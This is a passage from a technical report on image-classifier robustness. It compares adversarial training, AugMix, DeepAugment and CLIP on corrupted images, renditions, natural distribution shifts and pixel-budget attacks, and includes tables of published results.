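Resistance to attack is still a poor guide to which networks do well on renditions. Across all the non-standard models in the testbed, effective robustness to attacks correlates at only 0.30 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The model with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R (ρ = +29.1) was trained on extra data, and Taori and colleagues caution that such data may itself contain paintings and drawings.

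### How well tested is the texture explanation?

The usual explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine texture, which renditions replace, and more on outlines, which they keep.

Several results support parts of this account. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed everything but fine detail from ImageNet images, leaving patterns that people can barely see. Networks trained and tested on these images still classified more than 50% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues' filtering experiment showed that adversarially trained networks need less of this detail than ordinary ones.

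A more direct test is to change a network's use of texture without any attack. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, added stylised images to the training data of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a subset with a tenth of the ImageNet classes. Its accuracy on the matching classes of ImageNet-R rose from 33.2% to 35.1%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 86.6%. Making texture less reliable during training seems to help with renditions, though the gain is modest.

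The same researchers also trained networks adversarially with very small budgets, chosen for the best accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy on stylised images rose slightly, from 16.6% to 18.1% with L-infinity attacks and 17.7% with L2 attacks, but accuracy on renditions stayed at 33.2%. Perhaps the training has to suppress much of the fine detail before renditions benefit, which would also explain why the gains in ARES-Bench came with such a large loss of ordinary accuracy. The two studies use different networks and different numbers of classes, so this is only a guess. None of these experiments varies the reliance on texture while keeping the rest of adversarial training fixed, and Taori and colleagues leave open why adversarial training helps on ImageNet-R.

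### Noise and blur against fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues looked for a property of image damage that would predict when adversarial training helps. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, in which the low frequencies carry broad changes of light and colour and the high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies.

To find out which waves disturb a network, they added one at a time:

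x̃ = x + r · v · U,

where U is a wave with L2 norm 1, v is the size of the change and r is +1 or −1 at random. With v = 4 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest ones.

They then measured how much of each type of damage is fine detail. If C(x) is the damaged version of image x, and H is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies, the high-frequency share is

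‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖².

Adversarial training tended to help with types of damage that have a high share, such as noise, and it reduced accuracy most under fog, brightening and reduced contrast, which have a low share. The figures below are percent accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five strengths of damage. The last column is for a network without adversarial training, with high frequencies filtered out of every input image.

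| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Average over all 15 types | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

The filter is the best evidence that frequency plays a causal role, because it only removes fine detail yet produces much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training.

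Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the score. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but the mean corruption error worsened from 100, the ordinary network's score, to 108. This score averages the ratios of the two networks' error rates, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Under fog the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, while under shot noise it fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.5.

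The losses are harder to interpret, because the adversarially trained network was also 9.0 points less accurate on clean images. It lost only 5.3 points under reduced contrast, so that result may just reflect a weaker classifier. The loss under fog was larger, at 17.3 points, but it may have the same explanation. If fog lowers every standard network's accuracy by as much on the logit scale as it did for the standard network tested here, one with 87.3% clean accuracy would score about 70% under fog, slightly below the adversarially trained network's 72.6%. To show that the training itself causes harm, an experiment has to keep clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

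### Smaller attack budgets

Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images when the attack budget is small. Earlier studies had mostly tested networks trained for strong resistance to attack, and many researchers had concluded that adversarial training does little for corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 averaged 74.6% on corrupted images with ordinary training and 73.8% with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. With a budget of 1/255 it reached 82.7%, and with an L2 budget of 0.1 it reached 83.4%, so relative robustness is +8.1 and +8.8 points. Effective robustness must have risen by more, because clean accuracy fell, though only from 95.1% to 93.3% and 93.6% respectively. A one-step attack is enough at such small budgets, so adversarial training takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

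Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 can help on CIFAR-10-C, even though the damage there moves an image by an average L2 distance of between 0.4 and 13, depending on its type and strength. Ford and colleagues' formula shows how this can happen with random noise. If training keeps the nearest error 0.1 away, and the boundary is flat, the network reaches a 1% error rate only at σ = 0.1/2.33 = 0.043. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise of that strength has a typical length of 0.043 × √3072, or about 2.4. The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 2.2, so protection against the worst change of size 0.1 can carry over to random changes more than 20 times as large. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with other kinds of damage, but the formula doesn't cover those.

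The best budget varies with the damage, as these accuracies for L2 training show:

| L2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average over all 15 types | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

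Accuracy under fog and reduced contrast falls even at the smallest budget. At 0.1, clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but accuracy falls by 11.0 points under fog and 12.9 under reduced contrast. The loss of clean accuracy is too small to explain these drops, so adversarial training itself seems to reduce robustness to fog and low contrast. This network would help a camera that mostly has to cope with sensor noise, but not one that has to work in fog.

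The gains shrink on larger images. On the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, the best budgets raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7% with L-infinity attacks and to 48.4% with L2 attacks. On the full ImageNet, where the available networks were trained with larger budgets, the result resembles the one for video. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3 has 57.9% ordinary accuracy and averages 31.8% on corrupted images. SqueezeNet, a small standard network with 58.2% ordinary accuracy, averages 20.2%. Compared with a network of equal accuracy, the adversarially trained one does much better. Compared with its own baseline, it usually does worse: in ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C from 23.3 to 15.3. (The score appears to be 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better.)

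### Could a rule say in advance which shifts will benefit?

These results count against the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate, which implies that adversarial training should have no effect on noise, blur or video frames. The one-cause view also implies gains on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which did not appear. The conflict view is hard to reconcile with the results on renditions, where adversarial training helps even though backgrounds change a great deal. The view that the effect depends on the shift fits best, but it explains little unless someone can predict which shifts will benefit.

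Distance in pixels does not explain which shifts adversarial training helps with. A sketch is much further from a photograph than one video frame is from the next, yet adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions and lowered it on video. Fog and brightening change a CIFAR-10 image by similar distances, but adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 11.0 points under fog and 1.3 under brightening.

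The high-frequency share does better, and anyone can compute it before training a network. It also agrees with a pattern in Taori and colleagues' data. Networks with high effective robustness to noise or JPEG compression tend to be steadier across video frames, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.80, while for fog and reduced contrast the correlations run from −0.50 to −0.64. (The adversarially trained networks may account for most of this, since as a group they are steady on video, good with noise and bad with fog.)

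But the share doesn't always predict how adversarial training affects accuracy. Brightening adds almost the same amount everywhere in an image, so it is about as low in frequency as a change can be, yet small-budget training hardly hurts accuracy on brightened images. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the content of photographs is at low frequencies. The share is also undefined for ObjectNet or a collection of paintings, since there is no original image to subtract.

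A rule based on which cues a shift damages would cover those cases. Adversarial training should help when a shift corrupts fine texture but leaves coarse structure intact, make no difference when both remain about equally reliable, and hurt when the coarse structure itself fades, as in fog. This rule fits nearly all the results above, but that is expected because it was formulated after they were known.

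Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter suggests a way to predict which shifts adversarial training will help on. If an ordinary network trained behind such a filter beats an unfiltered one on a shift, adversarial training should help on that shift too. On CIFAR-10-C, this method correctly predicts whether adversarial training helps or hurts for 11 of the 15 types of corruption. On the other four, the filter helped but adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.3 points, less than it did on clean images. The method would also work for renditions and new photographs, because it needs only labelled test images.

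Recent work has not settled whether the cue rule holds. The gains Hesse and colleagues reported in 2025 fit the rule, but their score for new domains includes no test set on which the rule predicts a loss. In 2026, Wang and colleagues stated conditions in advance but did not check them on photographs.

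## Corruption-robust image models under attack

Adversarial training makes networks better at handling some kinds of corrupted images. If vulnerability to attack and vulnerability to corruption have the same cause, networks that handle corrupted images well should also be clearly harder to attack than ordinary ones. The training methods AugMix (2019) and DeepAugment (2020) are good test cases because they greatly improve accuracy on ImageNet-C without training on adversarial examples or any of the 15 corruption types in the test set.

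### AugMix

A network trained on one kind of damage tends to memorise it, so practice with one blur may not help with another. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this by making the training images as varied as possible. For each image, their program does the following:

1. Choose three random chains of edits. Each chain has one to three simple edits, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of brightness levels, and most edits have a random strength.
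2. Apply each chain to the original image, which gives three edited copies.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the copies pixel by pixel with these weights.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and compute m × original + (1 − m) × average.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get a second version of the image.

A long chain of edits can make an image unrecognisable, but blending the result with the original prevents this. The edits exclude noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast because these appear in ImageNet-C.

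The network then predicts class probabilities p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the two versions, and training minimises

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂).

L is the usual cross-entropy loss on the original image with label y, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions disagree:

JS(p₀; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ (KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]), with M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3.

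KL[p‖M] is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over the classes. If all three predictions are the same, JS is zero. If two of them give "cow" 90% and "camel" 10% while the third gives 60% and 40%, JS is about 0.06. Training uses the label only with the original image, so the edited versions train the network to make consistent predictions.

AugMix's mixing step and its Jensen-Shannon term both reduce error on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary Wide ResNet had an average error of 26.9%. Training on single random chains of augmentations cut this to 17.0%, mixing the chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the Jensen-Shannon term cut it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, and accuracy on uncorrupted images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 77.6%.

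### DeepAugment

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) used neural networks to edit images. Their method, DeepAugment, starts from a network whose output is an image much like its input. They used two such networks, one built to compress images and one to increase their resolution.

1. Distort the network's weights at random, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign.
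2. Feed in a training image, and also distort the signals that pass between the layers.
3. Save the output image with the original label.
4. Before each new image, restore the weights and draw new distortions with a probability of 5%, so a set of distortions lasts for about 20 images.

Each of the two networks produces one distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean images. The distorted images have odd colours and textures, but the objects stay recognisable. A variant with random, untrained image-to-image networks did about as well on ImageNet-R.

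Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-50:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 36.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 41.1 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 42.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 46.8 |

The ordinary network's corruption error is 76.7 here but 80.6 in the AugMix paper, although its accuracy on ordinary images is the same in both, so corruption errors are safe to compare only within one paper. The gains can also be smaller when other researchers train the networks. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 for 90 epochs instead of 180, and AugMix lowered its corruption error only from 87.5 to 83.1. Adding DeepAugment lowered it to 69.3.

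The gains of these networks extend beyond synthetic corruptions, since they also improve on ImageNet-R, which is a natural shift. With both methods, relative robustness on ImageNet-R is +10.7 points, and Taori and colleagues put effective robustness at +11.2. The two numbers are close because ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Error on 1,000 blurry photographs from the web also fell, from 58.7% to 51.7%.

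The networks showed no such benefit on other natural shifts. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained networks on North American shop fronts from Google StreetView and tested them on French ones. Their error was 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. On CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured 88.9% accuracy both with and without AugMix, although AugMix had raised the same network's accuracy on corrupted images from 71.7% to 89.1%. The networks are therefore robust to corruption and changes of style, but not to natural shift in general.

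### Attacks on corruption-trained networks

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained a ResNet-18 on ten kinds of image change at once, including noise, blur, lower contrast, rotation and blocked-out patches. They used ImageNet photographs grouped into five broad classes, and an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 83% of these correctly. They scored each network by the share of its clean accuracy that it kept when the images were changed. Training on the ten changes raised the average score across them from 0.85 to 0.97.

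The score barely changed under attack. It stayed at 0.02 under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and rose from 0.00 to 0.01 under projected gradient descent (PGD). The L-infinity budget varied at random from image to image, between about 1.3/255 and 12.8/255. Laugros and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps. A network trained on PGD examples scored 0.42 under the same PGD attack.

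They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but their results support this less well for the effect of adversarial training on robustness to common changes than for the reverse. Adversarial training did affect robustness to individual changes, though the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The PGD-trained network and the ordinary one both averaged 0.85 across the ten changes, but the PGD-trained network scored higher under noise (0.95 versus 0.81) and lower under reduced contrast (0.75 versus 0.87).

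Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *AugRmixAT*, attacked networks trained with AugMix and networks trained with Mixup, an augmentation method that averages two training images and their labels. They ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.003 within an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They did this once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes. The networks were a WideResNet-34-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. All figures are percent accuracies.

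| Data and training | Clean | Corrupted | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.06 | 77.29 | 56.30 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Mixup | 97.12 | 82.35 | 65.71 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 96.49 | 91.67 | 53.38 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.06 | 77.60 | 59.04 | 51.11 | 50.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 80.12 | 51.53 | 24.26 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
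| CIFAR-100, Mixup | 82.53 | 58.49 | 40.19 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 80.21 | 68.75 | 19.54 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 61.16 | 48.72 | 30.76 | 26.48 | 25.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 63.90 | 24.31 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, AugMix | 62.46 | 33.57 | 2.83 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 45.86 | 18.24 | 15.60 | 12.64 | 12.55 |

AugMix removed almost two thirds of the errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, yet its accuracy under the 20-step attacks is almost zero, like the ordinary network's. This contradicts the view that both kinds of robustness have one cause, at least at this attack budget. AugMix's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 53 images in 10,000 lower than the ordinary network's, and a second training run might well reverse that, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

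Another experiment by Liu, Shen and colleagues looks more like a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Their own method adds to the AugMix loss a second consistency term that compares predictions on clean and PGD-perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, multiplying the weight of the AugMix term by five raised accuracy on corrupted images from 89.3% to 91.1% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.2% to 39.0%. But this also reduced the relative weight of the adversarial term, so the network may simply have been trained less strongly to resist attacks.

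### How a one-step attack misleads

*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) states that Mixup slightly improves robustness to adversarial examples, but this depends on the attack. Under FGSM, Mixup raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.26% to 40.19%, well above the adversarially trained network's 30.76%. Under PGD with 20 steps, Mixup's accuracy is 0.05%, lower than the ordinary network's.

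The FGSM results on CIFAR-10 are just as misleading. With the same perturbation budget, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ in accuracy by 50 points under PGD but by less than 3 under FGSM (56.30% and 59.04%). Someone who ran only FGSM would think that adversarial training had achieved almost nothing.

FGSM's single full-budget step is the most damaging change only if the gradient keeps the same signs all the way. In an invented example, an image has two numbers, and the attacker may change them by u and v, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by

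1 − 0.2u − 0.1v + 1.5uv,

and the network errs when the lead is negative. At the clean image, raising either number slightly reduces the lead, so FGSM sets u = v = 1. But the last term then outweighs the others, and the lead grows from 1 to 2.2. PGD with steps of 0.1 starts in the same direction. After one step, though, the gradient for v has changed sign, so PGD goes on raising u and begins to lower v. After 12 steps it reaches u = 1 and v = −1, where the lead is −0.6 and the network errs.

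A training method can therefore raise accuracy under FGSM by curving the loss surface near the training images, without removing any misclassified inputs within the perturbation budget. Vanishing gradients can have a similar effect. Liu, Shen and colleagues do not determine which of these explains the Mixup result.

The problem remains when augmentation is combined with adversarial training. Interpolated Adversarial Training uses Mixup on both clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-100 it scores 58.07% under FGSM, compared with 30.76% for plain adversarial training. Under PGD with 20 steps, however, it scores slightly lower than plain adversarial training, 24.95% compared with 26.48%.

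Iterated attacks can also use too few steps. Liu, Shen and colleagues ran one PGD attack with 10 steps of 0.003, a total of 0.030, which is just under the budget. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 62.13% under this attack, higher than under FGSM. An attack that uses ten times as many gradients should do at least as much damage. With 20 steps, accuracy fell to 51.11%.

Corruption-robust models can also look robust when they are tested on adversarial examples made for another network. Liu, Shen and colleagues made adversarial examples for the ordinary CIFAR-100 network and tested other networks on them. The AugMix network classified 68.42% correctly, compared with 60.79% for the adversarially trained network. These perturbations were fixed in advance and not optimized against the AugMix network, so for that network they are much like ordinary corruption. A second ordinary network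 might have resisted them too, but the researchers didn't test one. In the experiment by Laugros and colleagues, training on common corruptions gave no protection even against perturbations made for another network.

### Why random edits miss the worst case

The calculation for linear models at the start of this report implies that a random change to an ImageNet crop has about 0.26% of the effect of an attack of the same size. The most damaging of a million random changes would still have only a little over 1% of the attack's effect. AugMix shows the network only 360 edited versions of each image over 180 epochs of ImageNet training.

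These versions are also far less varied than random noise. Once the program has chosen the edits, at most 12 numbers determine the result (nine strengths, two free mixing weights and the blend with the original). All versions with the same edits therefore lie on a surface of at most 12 dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional space. Consistent predictions on many such surfaces can make a network steadier in other directions too, as its results on unseen types of damage show. But the loss does not specifically target the direction in which the network is weakest. DeepAugment distorts images in more complex ways, but the classifier sees the same two distorted copies of each image in every epoch.

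Wang, Xiao and colleagues illustrated the difference by plotting the internal features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. AugMix images spread around the clean images of their class, but very few were near the boundaries between classes, where PGD images clustered. The plot is two-dimensional and shows a few hundred images per class, so it is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

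Random sampling should work much better when the attacker can vary only a few numbers, and it does. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested networks on the worst of 10 random spatial changes to each image, and AugMix raised accuracy from 30.3% to 54.3%. Its training includes rotations and shifts, which two or three numbers can describe, so 10 random attempts cover many of the possibilities. The test still lowered the AugMix network's accuracy by 42 points, from 96.3% on the unchanged images.

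In a frequency analysis, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues added single waves to CIFAR-10 images, as Yin and colleagues had done. High-frequency waves pushed the ordinary network's error above 80%. The AugMix network made far fewer errors on them and stayed robust to low-frequency waves, so by this measure it seems to have the benefits of adversarial training without the losses at low frequencies. The test is weaker than an attack, however, because each wave is a single direction fixed in advance, while an attacker can combine thousands of waves with whichever signs do the most damage.

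### Budgets too large to show a small gain

Training on varied images may move the nearest errors further away even if accuracy at 8/255 is near zero. AugMix cut the error under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C from 52.6% to 16.4%, and by Ford and colleagues' formula, the nearest errors should then be further away.

The formula also shows why an attack at 8/255 would not detect this. An L-infinity budget of 0.031 on a CIFAR image allows an L2 distance of up to 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. If the boundary is flat and the weights are about equal, a network that puts the nearest error out of reach would need to keep its error rate down to 1% under noise with σ = 1.7/2.33 ≈ 0.74, about three quarters of the full brightness range. Noise that strong would hide most of the picture. A network could therefore double or triple its distance to the nearest error and still have almost no accuracy at 8/255.

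If transfer depends on the shift, training on noise should help somewhat against attacks with small budgets. Laugros and colleagues included noise in their training, but even their smallest budget, 1.3/255, was probably too large to test this. Their photographs are roughly 224 by 224 pixels, and at that size the budget allows an L2 distance of about 2. A better test would measure the distance to the nearest error directly or use budgets well below one brightness step.

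### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence on small images is limited but fairly conclusive. None of these evaluations used AutoAttack, but a stronger attack could only lower the AugMix network's 0.23% accuracy under attack.

There is much less evidence for full-size images. Neither of the papers that introduced AugMix and DeepAugment tests them against an attack. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested DeepAugment only on corrupted images. Laugros and colleagues used larger photographs, but with five classes and their own augmentation. The accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix probably collapses under PGD as well, since an attacker can change more pixels, but these studies did not measure it.

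They also date from 2019 to 2022. Among newer ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues found that training Transformers on extra data made them more resistant to corruption but less robust to attack. AugMix uses random edits rather than extra data, so this finding can't confirm the AugMix result, but it shows that on ImageNet, too, a network can improve on corrupted images without becoming harder to attack.

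## Image-text models: robust to natural shift, easy to attack

Image-text models are a harder test for the one-cause view than AugMix and DeepAugment, because they do well on most natural test sets without training on adversarial examples. If the view is right, they should also be harder to fool with adversarial attacks than ordinary classifiers.

The best-known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million web images, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

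### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same dimension. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, so their inner product measures how similar their directions are.

Training works on batches of N image-caption pairs. It adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other N − 1 captions in the batch. Let u_j be the vector for image j and v_j the vector for its caption. In the formula that Goel, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *CYCLIP*, give for this contrastive loss, image j contributes

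−ln [ exp(u_j · v_j / t) / Σ_k exp(u_j · v_k / t) ],

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature t, which the model also learns, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. Each caption contributes a matching term that compares it with all the images, and the loss is the average over both kinds of term.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs and t is 0.05. A photograph of a cow has similarity 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to a caption about a camel. The fraction in the formula is 0.88, and the photograph's contribution to the loss is 0.13. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the loss compared each image's own caption with 32,767 wrong ones.

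This training involves no fixed list of classes. To classify ImageNet photographs, the user builds a classifier from the class names:

1. Put each class name into sentences such as "a photo of a cow". OpenAI uses 80 such templates for ImageNet.
2. Run the text encoder on every sentence, average the vectors for each class, and scale the average back to length 1.
3. Run the image encoder on the photograph and choose the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector.

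Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled training images for the task. After step 2 the class vectors stay fixed, so the classifier is an image encoder followed by a linear layer, like most ordinary classifiers. An attacker can therefore use the same gradient attacks as before, with the similarities as the scores g(z).

### Accuracy on new photographs, paintings and sketches

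Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, a large ViT, with an ordinary ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, later tested smaller CLIP models on their RoZ benchmark, which also includes synthetic shifts and attacks. The first two columns of percent accuracies below come from Radford and colleagues, and the last two from RoZ.

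| Test set | Ordinary ResNet-101 | CLIP, large ViT | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 62.7 | 52.6 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 35.1 | 60.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 22.2 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 0.8 | 22.8 |

Because the first two models have equal ordinary accuracy, the difference between them on each shifted set is roughly CLIP's effective robustness (ρ). It ranges from 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 to 74.4 on ImageNet-A, though the ImageNet-A figure is large partly because the collectors chose images that fool a ResNet. Adversarial training had produced no comparable effective robustness on ObjectNet. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP shrinks the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

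The two ResNet-50s differ less in architecture but more in ordinary accuracy. CLIP's version is 16.3 points less accurate on ImageNet, yet it is more accurate on every shifted set in the table except ImageNetV2. There it scores 10.1 points lower, so anyone who wants to label photographs like those in ImageNetV2 should choose the ordinary network. Its ρ is still positive. For a standard network with 59.9% ordinary accuracy, the line fitted to ARES-Bench predicts 46.7% on ImageNetV2, about 6 points less than CLIP achieves. (This is a rough figure, because most of the networks behind that line are far more accurate.)

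Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude that CLIP has higher raw accuracy than the corresponding standard models on every natural test set except ImageNetV2. Their figures support this for ResNets but not for ViTs. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores lower than the standard ViT-B/32 on five of the seven natural sets, and its ViT-B/16 scores lower on four. The standard ViTs may have had extra training data. The standard ViT-B/16 gets 84.2% on ImageNet, whereas a base ViT trained only on the usual ImageNet data reached 75.8% in ARES-Bench. CLIP's ViTs probably still have positive effective robustness, since their ImageNet accuracy is 15 to 17 points lower, but they are more accurate than the standard ViTs only on paintings, sketches and, for ViT-B/16, ObjectNet.

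Radford and colleagues used the labelled ImageNet training set to train a new linear classifier on the output of CLIP's image encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the natural test sets fell slightly. The improvement seems to come mainly from patterns specific to ImageNet.

### Attacks within a pixel budget

Wang, Jia and colleagues tested resistance to attack on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their attacks included FGSM and BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random starting point. They also used BIM with momentum to make perturbations for an ordinary ResNet-152, then transferred these to the models being tested.

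| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 50,000 images) | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| FGSM, one step | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| BIM, iterated | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SPSA, without gradients | 59.6 | 29.8 |
| Perturbations made for a ResNet-152 | 47.9 | 52.3 |

The BIM result matters most for the one-cause view. CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R gave it no protection against an attacker who can compute gradients. The other three CLIP-and-standard pairs in RoZ give almost the same result, with every CLIP model at 0% and the ordinary networks at 2.1% or less. But we can't tell from accuracies this close to zero whether CLIP is weaker than an ordinary network, because a perturbation of 8/255 is more than enough to defeat both.

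SPSA does separate them. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's output probabilities. The attacker picks a random list r of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the image, and measures the loss after a small step h in that direction and in the opposite one. The quantity

r · [L(x + hr) − L(x − hr)] / 2h,

averaged over many random lists, approximates the gradient, which the attacker then follows as in PGD. The ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 59.6%, a drop of 16.5 points, and CLIP fell from 59.9% to 29.8%, a drop of 30.1. The ordinary network kept 78% of its clean accuracy and CLIP kept 50%. With only 1,000 attacked images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

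BIM had already found an error within the same budget for nearly every image, so the 59.6% is not a useful measure of robust accuracy. It shows that a noisy search of at most 20 rounds often misses an ordinary network's errors but finds CLIP's more easily.

Attacks also succeeded against CLIP with smaller changes than against the ordinary ResNet-50. For each attack, Wang, Jia and colleagues searched for the smallest successful change to each image and reported the median. With DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary, the median was 0.0020 for the ResNet-50 and 0.0002 for CLIP, or about half and one twentieth of a brightness step. With SPSA, the medians were 0.028 and 0.003, or 7.1 and 0.8 steps.

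The medians cover all the images, which may exaggerate the difference. If an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a perturbation of zero, then 40% of CLIP's values are zero, compared with 24% of the ordinary network's. Among the images that each model classifies correctly, ranked from most to least fragile, the overall median would then fall about a sixth of the way through for CLIP and about a third of the way through for the ordinary network.

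### Is CLIP weaker than an ordinary classifier?

On ImageNet, the CLIP model in each of RoZ's four pairs loses more accuracy under SPSA than the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ViTs again do better than CLIP's, but the ordinary ResNets do worse. The ordinary ResNet-50, with a linear layer fitted to CIFAR-10, keeps 1.1% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 18.4% for CLIP's ResNet-50.

The ordinary ViT-B/16's 91.1% accuracy under BIM on CIFAR-10 looks wrong, because its accuracy under DeepFool is 0% with the same budget. BIM must have failed for some technical reason, perhaps vanishing gradients like those Croce and Hein found in published defences. Wang, Jia and colleagues include this entry in their average accuracy under attack, which makes the ordinary networks look more robust than they are.

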